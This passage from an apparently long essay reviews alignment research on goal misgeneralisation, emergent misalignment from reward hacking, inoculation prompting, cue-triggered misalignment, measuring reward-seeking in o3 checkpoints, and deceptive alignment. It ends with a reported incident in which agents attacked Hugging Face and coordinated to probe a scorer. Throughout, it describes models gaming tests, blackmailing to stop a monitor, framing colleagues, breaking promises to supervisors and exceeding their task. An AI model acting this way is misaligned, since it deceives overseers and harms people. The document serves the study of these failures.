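Going from none to 2% makes selection possible, and going from 2% to 20% makes it about ten times as fast. The number of generations is only an illustration, because CoinRun agents learn by gradient updates and don't start out as an even mixture. But training them took 200 million time steps, which leaves plenty of time for a weak pressure to act.

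Training cases that separate possible goals eliminate only the goals that fail in those cases. In another maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large, possibly because "go to the corner, then look for cheese" worked in all of these mazes. Less variety was needed in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to learn to collect them anywhere. Two games are too few to establish a general rule about how much variety is needed.

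A developer also has to think of the wrong goal before building cases that expose it. This is easy in hindsight for CoinRun, but harder for language models, which have far more possible goals. For example, when Rentschler and Roberts supplied only correct answers with their training problems, the training did not distinguish solving a problem from justifying the given answer. One alternative is to have the agent keep learning after release. The *CoinRun* paper describes an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without any reward there. It turned back for the coin, while the standard agent stayed stuck at the end.

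### Habits that spread

A CoinRun agent starts as a random network, but a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before it receives any reward. That text includes a great deal about what sort of person cheats, so training the model to do one bad thing may also bring out other bad behavior.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. These models had learned by imitating examples, without a grader. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to game the tests in the company's own coding tasks also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety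 research, although the tests had never rewarded either.

Jose and Stastny (2026) describe a smaller and more controlled version in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 short programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, in the style of ImpossibleBench. The prompt hinted at two tricks that would pass the tests: ending the program before any test ran, and recognising the test inputs and returning the expected results. By the end of training, which lasted only 24 updates, the runs that had learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time.

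Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations that had nothing to do with programming tests:

- In one, a new monitoring system was about to go into service, and the model had information it could use to blackmail someone into stopping it.
- In another, the model worked as a trading assistant and could get its own role expanded by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.
- For the rest, an automated auditor invented 101 conversations that probed for deception, cooperation with misuse and similar faults, and a judge scored them on eight scales.

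Each run's score was the average of its results. The runs that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and their misalignment began to rise when the hacking began. Misalignment did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. Training on the same problems with the loopholes closed did not raise it either, so the coding practice itself is an unlikely cause.

The average does not identify a particular goal, since a model that frames a colleague may want more influence or may just have taken on the role of an unscrupulous assistant. But a habit of passing tests can't fully explain these results, because the trading firm and most of the other situations had no tests to pass. The results also don't require reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards.

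### The same trick with permission

Jose and Stastny repeated the training but told the models in the prompt that their only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models learned to hack as before, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. This technique, called inoculation prompting, describes a bad behaviour as acceptable during training so that the model does not generalise from it to other bad behaviour.

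It may seem odd that permission to cheat should make a model better behaved. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it could. Treat the starting model as a mixture of two dispositions, 95% careful and 5% unscrupulous. Without permission, the careful disposition games the tests in 1% of attempts and the unscrupulous one in 80%, and only gamed attempts pass. If $p$ is the unscrupulous share, and $w_u$ and $w_c$ are the two pass rates, one round of selection in proportion to passes gives

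$$p' = \frac{p\,w_u}{p\,w_u + (1-p)\,w_c} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 81\%$$

When the developers permit gaming the tests, the careful disposition also does it in 80% of attempts, because that is what the developers say they want. Both dispositions then pass equally often, so the unscrupulous disposition's share stays at 5%.

The formula is also Bayes' rule. The share after selection equals the probability that an observer would assign to the unscrupulous disposition after seeing one gamed test. An unauthorised trick is strong evidence of bad character and an authorised one is hardly any, so in this simple model, selecting for unauthorised tricks raises the unscrupulous share much more than selecting for authorised ones. A real network isn't a mixture of two fixed characters, but the calculation fits the Anthropic researchers' suggestion that inoculation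 works by interrupting a link between cheating and wider misbehaviour that the model learned from its original training text.

Both versions of the experiment used the same evaluator and equally strict tests, which rewarded the same tricks at nearly the same final rate. The only planned difference was the description of the task, yet the models from the two versions behaved differently, both in the trading firm and elsewhere. Knowing exactly which behaviour a criterion rewards is therefore not enough to predict the goal that behaviour will come to serve.

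### Teaching the attitude in advance

An inoculation prompt has to be present throughout training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could get the same effect beforehand, which would help when the developer doesn't control later training. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as imitation news articles, in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. They trained the model on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before without the inoculation prompt.

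The documents had their intended effect on every direct measure. The model's answers were favourable to reward hacking, stayed favourable in debates and under hostile prompts, and were more approving of its own gamed solutions than the original model's were. After learning to hack, however, the model was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

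The two groups' scores don't overlap, though there were only nine runs. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the observed division is the most extreme, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. The documents had already raised misalignment before the reinforcement learning, but only in the blackmail scenario. The difference between the groups remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out (p = 0.016). The document-trained models also learned to hack sooner. This probably doesn't explain their higher scores, because the updates nearly stop once every answer passes, so each run received about the same amount of training in hacking regardless of when it began.

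Documents a model is trained on can steer how its later learning carries over to new situations. In a separate experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not previously have. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack alone substantially changed the model's answers to moral questions. But a model that was trained on the documents and then learned to hack gave reasons based on consequences significantly more often.

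Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can create a new association but can't reliably override an old one. The invented articles contained about 200 million tokens, compared with hundreds of billions or trillions in the original training text. That difference could plausibly explain a small effect, but not why the documents made matters worse. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment even while praising hacking. They tested only one model on one set of tasks and adjusted it with small add-on weights, so a larger or more specific set of documents might still work.

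The inoculation prompt also worked on the document-trained models, although one of its wordings was unreliable. In this experiment, what the model read about its task during training mattered more than the opinion it had learned to express. A developer who checks a model's attitude by asking about it, even with hostile follow-up questions, may learn little about how the next round of training will affect the model.

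### A replication with mixed results

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with open models. They trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. In the main version, they described the loopholes in the prompt but asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use the loopholes under most settings.

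Misalignment spread much less consistently. In the four runs the team identified as the worst of this version, it averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across several evaluations. Most of that came from the blackmail and framing scenarios, which Jose and Stastny later adapted. One model with 32 billion parameters framed its colleague in 27% of trials, while the largest model barely changed. These percentages can't be compared directly with Jose and Stastny's scores because the evaluations and judges differ.

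The team tested inoculation on the smallest model, with six versions of the prompt that ranged from forbidding the hacks to requesting them. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest when the prompt requested it. Inoculation had no measurable benefit, and misalignment in the blackmail and framing scenarios was highest with the inoculation prompts.

This result conflicts with Jose and Stastny's, but it is weak evidence because there was only one run for each version of the prompt, and results can vary widely between runs by chance. When the team trained the same small model twice on documents about the loopholes and then on the programming problems, changing only the random seed, one of the resulting models framed its colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%. In the comments on the post by Golechha and colleagues, a reader pointed to the low rates and wide error bars, and the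 reply agreed that they made it hard to say much about inoculation. The runs also included a penalty for diverging from the starting model, and later tests suggested that there is more misalignment to prevent without this penalty.

Jose and Stastny used five runs for each condition and got a clear effect, so the evidence for inoculation is stronger than the evidence against it, at least for their model. The replication is better evidence that misalignment spreads unreliably than that inoculation fails. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* contrasts Anthropic's strong, consistent effect with the inconsistent one in the open models, and also reports that some models trained only by reinforcement learning learned to hack without becoming severely misaligned. If the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour comes from a model's earlier training, it should vary from model to model,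 as these results do.

### Misalignment behind a cue

A low score after inoculation could mean that the model never acquired the wider misbehaviour, or that the evaluation did not contain whatever triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad training examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and describing the bad behaviour as acceptable. With each remedy, the models looked fine on the standard questions. The researchers then added cues from the training data to the same kinds of question.

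| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes among harmless recipes | A fishing trip in place of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code among ordinary conversations | Answer formatted as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary conversations | Answer formatted as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
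| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the recipe experiment, every recipe with fish contained poison and no other recipe did. The model answered normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, it sometimes gave harmful answers that had nothing to do with recipes. The cue therefore triggered broad misbehaviour, not just a narrow rule about fish.

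Training afterwards on 10,000 ordinary conversations reduced misaligned answers to less than half a per cent, even with the cue. Dilution was a much less effective remedy. The figures also depend on the model. After training on code for teaching, GPT-4o showed almost none of the effect seen in GPT-4.1.

Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behaviour they are meant to suppress. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all to questions with an unusual formatting instruction. Models trained without an inoculation prompt claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers to questions with that formatting. Dubiński and colleagues then trained other models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of these ten models almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without the instruction, but did so nearly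 every time when tested with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the claim back in many cases, so the models responded more to the wording than to its meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and only instructions very close to it revived the behaviour.

An update makes a behaviour more likely given everything in the prompt. A network can fit the training data by changing its behaviour in general, by tying the change to particular features of the prompt, or by doing both. Dubiński and colleagues think the remedies mostly remove the general change and leave part of the change tied to prompt features.

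Their experiments trained models to imitate written answers, and reinforcement learning may well do better. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from examples it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the original inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. For a DeepSeek model, including written reasoning in the examples reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's training uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, and its researchers reported that inoculation cut misalignment by 75% to 90%. But their evaluations did not include the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed misalignment that depends on it.

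Anthropic had seen another version of the problem without inoculation. When its researchers gave the hacking models further safety training on ordinary conversations, misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Someone who knows the training data can include the right cues in tests, but an outside evaluator who doesn't would have to guess them, and few would think to try a cue as unrelated to bad intentions as a mention of fish.

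## Systems that model their evaluator

Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying programs, wanted to learn how these digital organisms come to tolerate high mutation rates. The organisms earned extra processor time by performing certain tasks, so a mutation that helped with a task also made them copy faster, which would have obscured the effect. Lehman and colleagues recount that, to prevent such improvements, he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

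Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then started rising again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs but to copy quickly everywhere else.

Random mutation and unequal survival are enough to produce this behavior without any organism knowing about the test, just as they were enough to produce Sims's falling towers. Suppose a mutation makes a program halt whenever it reads a particular number, and that number is among the test's inputs. The program's descendants inherit the mutation and all halt before copying in the test, so the test can't detect which of them have improved. The test still removes every faster-copying mutant from other lines, so this line eventually outnumbers them.

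Ofria first drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. That helped, but copying rates still rose because some organisms began performing the useful tasks only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Because this method measured copying in the main environment, organisms could no longer evade removal by copying slowly only during a test.

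### From a fixed response to a belief

The organisms' trick depended on particular inputs. If Ofria had switched to a different fixed set, the trick would have stopped working, and the organisms would have had to evolve a new one. A language model is trained on text about tests, graders and training, so it may be able to infer what an unfamiliar grader rewards and act on that immediately.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree. A model seeks reward to the extent that it has some notion of its grader and acts on what it thinks that grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of a safety test or a monitor after release. A system that merely earns a lot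 of reward does not count as reward-seeking, and Ofria's organisms do not count because they had no representation of a grader. Reward-seeking can also vary with the situation, so a model might think about graders in programming tasks but hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal that it is modelling its evaluator. Højmark and colleagues studied saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two of these checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%, so written reasoning does not always match behaviour. Similarly, Anthropic reported that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt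 nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

A more direct approach is to tell the model in its prompt what the grader wants and see whether it complies. OpenAI considers this unreliable because models can be suspicious of claims in their prompts. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognised the stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. The model's choice may reflect a guess about what a second, unstated grader wants.

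### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The alternative is to change what the model believes before the test begins. Højmark and colleagues did this by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as if some claim about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on this information, because a model might imitate that behaviour.

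Most of the claims were about which of two Python styles the grader prefers. One was that it prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, to ordinary loops. The other two choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that catches errors and code that fails immediately. None of these choices has a right answer, and all come up in many kinds of program.

Teaching the model only about the grader's preferences gave misleading results. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and wrote comprehensions.

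Højmark and colleagues therefore put the grader in conflict with another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be how often the model shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants it and the other authority $D$ wants its opposite. The measure is then

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

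Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions in 90% of programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap near zero. A general tendency to write comprehensions raises both rates, so it doesn't by itself produce a gap.

For averages over several features, the paper compares log-odds instead of percentages:

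$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the gap. This helps when a feature is already very common or very rare, since a rate of 98% can rise by only two points however strongly the model responds.

The two copies of the model are meant to differ only in what they believe each authority wants. Each of the two sets of claims came with about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens, so neither authority got more coverage. If behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, then the belief about the grader is causing the behaviour. This tests a goal by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same.

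To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points when the grader and users had conflicting preferences about comprehensions. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, since the training did move the gaps towards users, but the method still did not identify the authority that version was trained to please.

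### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment covers four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for o3, without safety training. The four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law) make six pairs. Each pair was combined with three style features and two directions, so every checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies. These copies then wrote code for 14 sets of tasks.

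In the three pairs that included the grader, the gap in the grader's favour tended to widen over the run. The gap changed relatively little in the other three pairs, which are the study's most useful control. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, we would expect them to respond more strongly to users, leaders and European law as well. The widening was clearest on short Python tasks and weak or uncertain on some others, including the more realistic programming exercises.

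Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In the new task, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish a program but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The agent must then either break its promise or leave the program unfinished. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

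| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. In one late transcript, the model describes its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then carries it out, though the team picked its example transcripts for clarity. The pattern also held in a second task, where an agent had to falsify a report to succeed.

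The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Their main effect was to make the model keep its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In that condition, the documents also described a leadership that wanted tasks completed, so the model was honest despite what it had learned about its developers' wishes. The model would have done well on a safety test that it believed rewarded honesty.

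The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under both conditions. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient overall, whichever authority favoured it. The gap between the two conditions is therefore a better guide than either rate alone.

### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on programming tasks where editing the test files earned full reward. A model could learn to do this as a narrow habit, without having a goal that involves graders. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models, using documents that never mentioned the exploits.

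In short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three pairs with the grader, rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 after it learned to cheat. The gap for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rose from 2 points to 15. These results agree with Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to the training and reasoned more openly about reward.

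Learning to change test files made these models more responsive to the grader's supposed taste in Python style. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain this. In earlier experiments, reward hacking had generalised to blackmail and framing colleagues, though attempts to replicate this had mixed results. The generalisation here is less surprising because it is closer to what the reward encouraged, but the evidence comes from only two models, and the effect in one is small.

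### How far the measurement can be trusted

Højmark and colleagues list many limits. The evidence that reward-seeking grew comes from one training run of one model family. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% does not apply to the public version of o3. Most of the tasks were short and simple, whereas the researchers most want to know what a model is pursuing during long research projects.

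The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. A gap of zero in a new model could mean that it doesn't seek reward, or that it never recalled the documents while programming. Models often stated the claims when asked directly but failed to use them in more complicated settings. More capable models might detect that somebody has altered their beliefs, which would make their behaviour hard to interpret.

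Some documents may also have been more believable than others, which could bias the comparison between the grader and the leadership within one checkpoint. But this does not explain well a change between checkpoints trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the rise, such as the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and judged that none accounted for it.

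Nearly all the published rates come from one trained copy per condition, so the error bars reflect the number of test answers, not the variation between training runs. In a check on a smaller model, five repeated runs differed by no more than 6 points. Those runs shared over 80% of their documents, so 6 points is a minimum estimate of the variation. Even several times that amount could not explain the difference between 16 and 78 points. Variation between runs matters more for the smaller gaps, such as Kimi's.

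Finally, the measure only compares the grader with three other authorities. Something outside that list, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence behaviour more than any of the four.

### Why selection may not remove a reward-seeker

When training produces an unwanted goal, the usual remedy is to add cases in which that goal leads to a lower score. Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough to change what the agents learned. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail for reward-seeking. Their argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

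1. Training strengthens or weakens behaviour according to its score, whatever the reason behind the behaviour.
2. A competent reward-seeker with accurate beliefs about the grader does whatever the grader rewards.
3. Where the grader rewards what the developers intended, this model behaves like one that wants what they intended, and both get the same score.
4. Where the grader is wrong, the reward-seeker does what the grader rewards and gets the higher score.
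5. Selection therefore either leaves reward-seeking alone or favours it.

In the Price equation, let $z = 1$ for a reward-seeker and $z = 0$ for a model with the intended goal. Premises 3 and 4 imply that the covariance between $z$ and fitness is zero or positive. An agent that always runs right in CoinRun fails when the coin is on the left, but an accurate reward-seeker would go left, because the reward is there. Adding more varied cases doesn't select against a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each one.

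The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because real models make mistakes about their graders. Suppose half of a population seeks reward but misjudges the grader in 5% of tasks and scores 0 on those, while the other half has the intended goal and always scores 1. Selection then reduces the reward-seekers to less than 1% of the population within 90 generations.

But reward-seekers may also learn from their mistakes. If their error rate starts at 5% and falls by a tenth every generation, selection stops reducing their share at about 38%. The outcome depends on whether training removes the reward-seekers before it teaches them to predict the grader. In a single network, the same update could do both, and it isn't clear which effect would dominate.

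Safety training that penalises a model for lying in one setting may weaken its tendency to lie, or may only teach it that graders in that setting check for lies. Højmark and colleagues cite what they call preliminary support for the second possibility from Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

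Developers have more options with the first premise, which holds as long as the score depends only on outputs. They can also examine a network's internal activity, or compare copies with different beliefs as this study did. They can also influence a model through training that doesn't reward its behaviour, such as reading documents or imitating examples. Selection is only one term in the Price equation, so a trait that selection doesn't affect can still decline for other reasons.

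Teaching models good conduct before reinforcement learning does not always prevent gaming, though. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained models on rules that included never gaming an evaluation, and the models still learned to game coding tests when reinforcement learning rewarded it.

The conclusion also covers only reward-seekers that already exist and does not show that training will produce them. For that, Højmark and colleagues rely on the observation that tracking the grader works under almost any reward, so a model trained on many different tasks gains more from it than from a trick that works on only one. The rising gap in the o3 run is consistent with this, but one run isn't enough to establish a general pattern.

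### Reward as an end or as a means

A reward-seeker might value the grader's approval for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might want something else and seek approval because a badly graded model risks being changed, while a well-graded one preserves its options and may gain influence later. They call this instrumental reward-seeking, citing Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Joe Carlsmith (2023).

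A model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants it only as protection look the same under supervision. They could behave differently once supervision ends or can no longer affect them. The first model then has nothing definite to aim at, so its behaviour is hard to predict. The second has no further reason to behave as the grader liked and can pursue whatever goal it was protecting. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment, a model behaves perfectly throughout training and very differently after release.

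*Measuring Reward-Seeking* does not distinguish between the two kinds of reward-seeking. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a later post by one of its authors, calls the instrumental kind far more concerning and acknowledges that all of the paper's results fit both. A model's written reasoning may not show which kind it is either, because the model can discuss how to please a grader without mentioning why it wants to.

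The post proposes varying whether a model believes the grader has any power over its long-term aims, rather than what it believes the grader prefers. One copy of the model might learn that the grader's scores decide which model the company keeps, and another that the scores are archived and affect nothing. A model that values approval for its own sake should try to please both graders, while one that seeks approval only for protection should lose interest in the second. However, researchers have to assume a particular long-term aim to design the test, and a model with a different aim might not react.

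In 2022, Turner argued that reward is not generally what trained agents optimise. Some readers see reward hacking as a refutation, and he has since replied that the term covers two behaviours. In the first, a system meets its specification in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected test results directly into its program. In the second, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it. He says that his essay was about the second, and that nearly all observed cases are of the first. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a Claude model towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

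That reply works against the argument that cheating shows a desire for reward, because many motives could lead to exploiting a test, for example by returning stored answers. The experiments with opposite beliefs are harder to dismiss, because they measure whether behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, not whether a model cheats. In the honesty condition, the late o3 checkpoint usually left the program unfinished when it believed that the grader would approve. This resembles Turner's own criterion, which is preferring reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

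This only partly matches Turner's current criteria, which require that preference in more than 70% of cases across varied settings, arising from ordinary training, together with attempts to influence the reward signal. Keeping a promise is not an attempt to influence that signal, and a model might keep one for several reasons. Turner also accepts that one of his original arguments doesn't apply to language models, which already know what reward is when reinforcement learning starts. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

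### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood.

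Many of the agents had tasks that no one could complete as instructed. The benchmark's developers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible in this way. As in ImpossibleBench, agents could pass these tasks only by using a trick, and many started studying the scorer.

METR analysed the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

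| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate. AI agents assigned the labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The ranking of motives is therefore less certain than these percentages make it seem, although the agents' own messages also show strong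 interest in the scorer.

The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. Within hours they had worked out which answers the scorer would accept, but they thought it would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and according to METR the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent most of their effort over the following days on a check that was not running. A reward-seeker with accurate beliefs about the scorer would have stopped early. Such accuracy protects reward-seeking from being selected against, but here it might also have prevented much of the damage.

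The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. It is less clear that each agent was pursuing its own reward, because some took risks that would probably make them fail their own task in order to learn something about the scorer that could help the others. Several of these agents believed their own runs could no longer pass, but one still had a large budget left and hesitated before agreeing. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included cooperation with other agents in certain cases, which may have contributed. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour.
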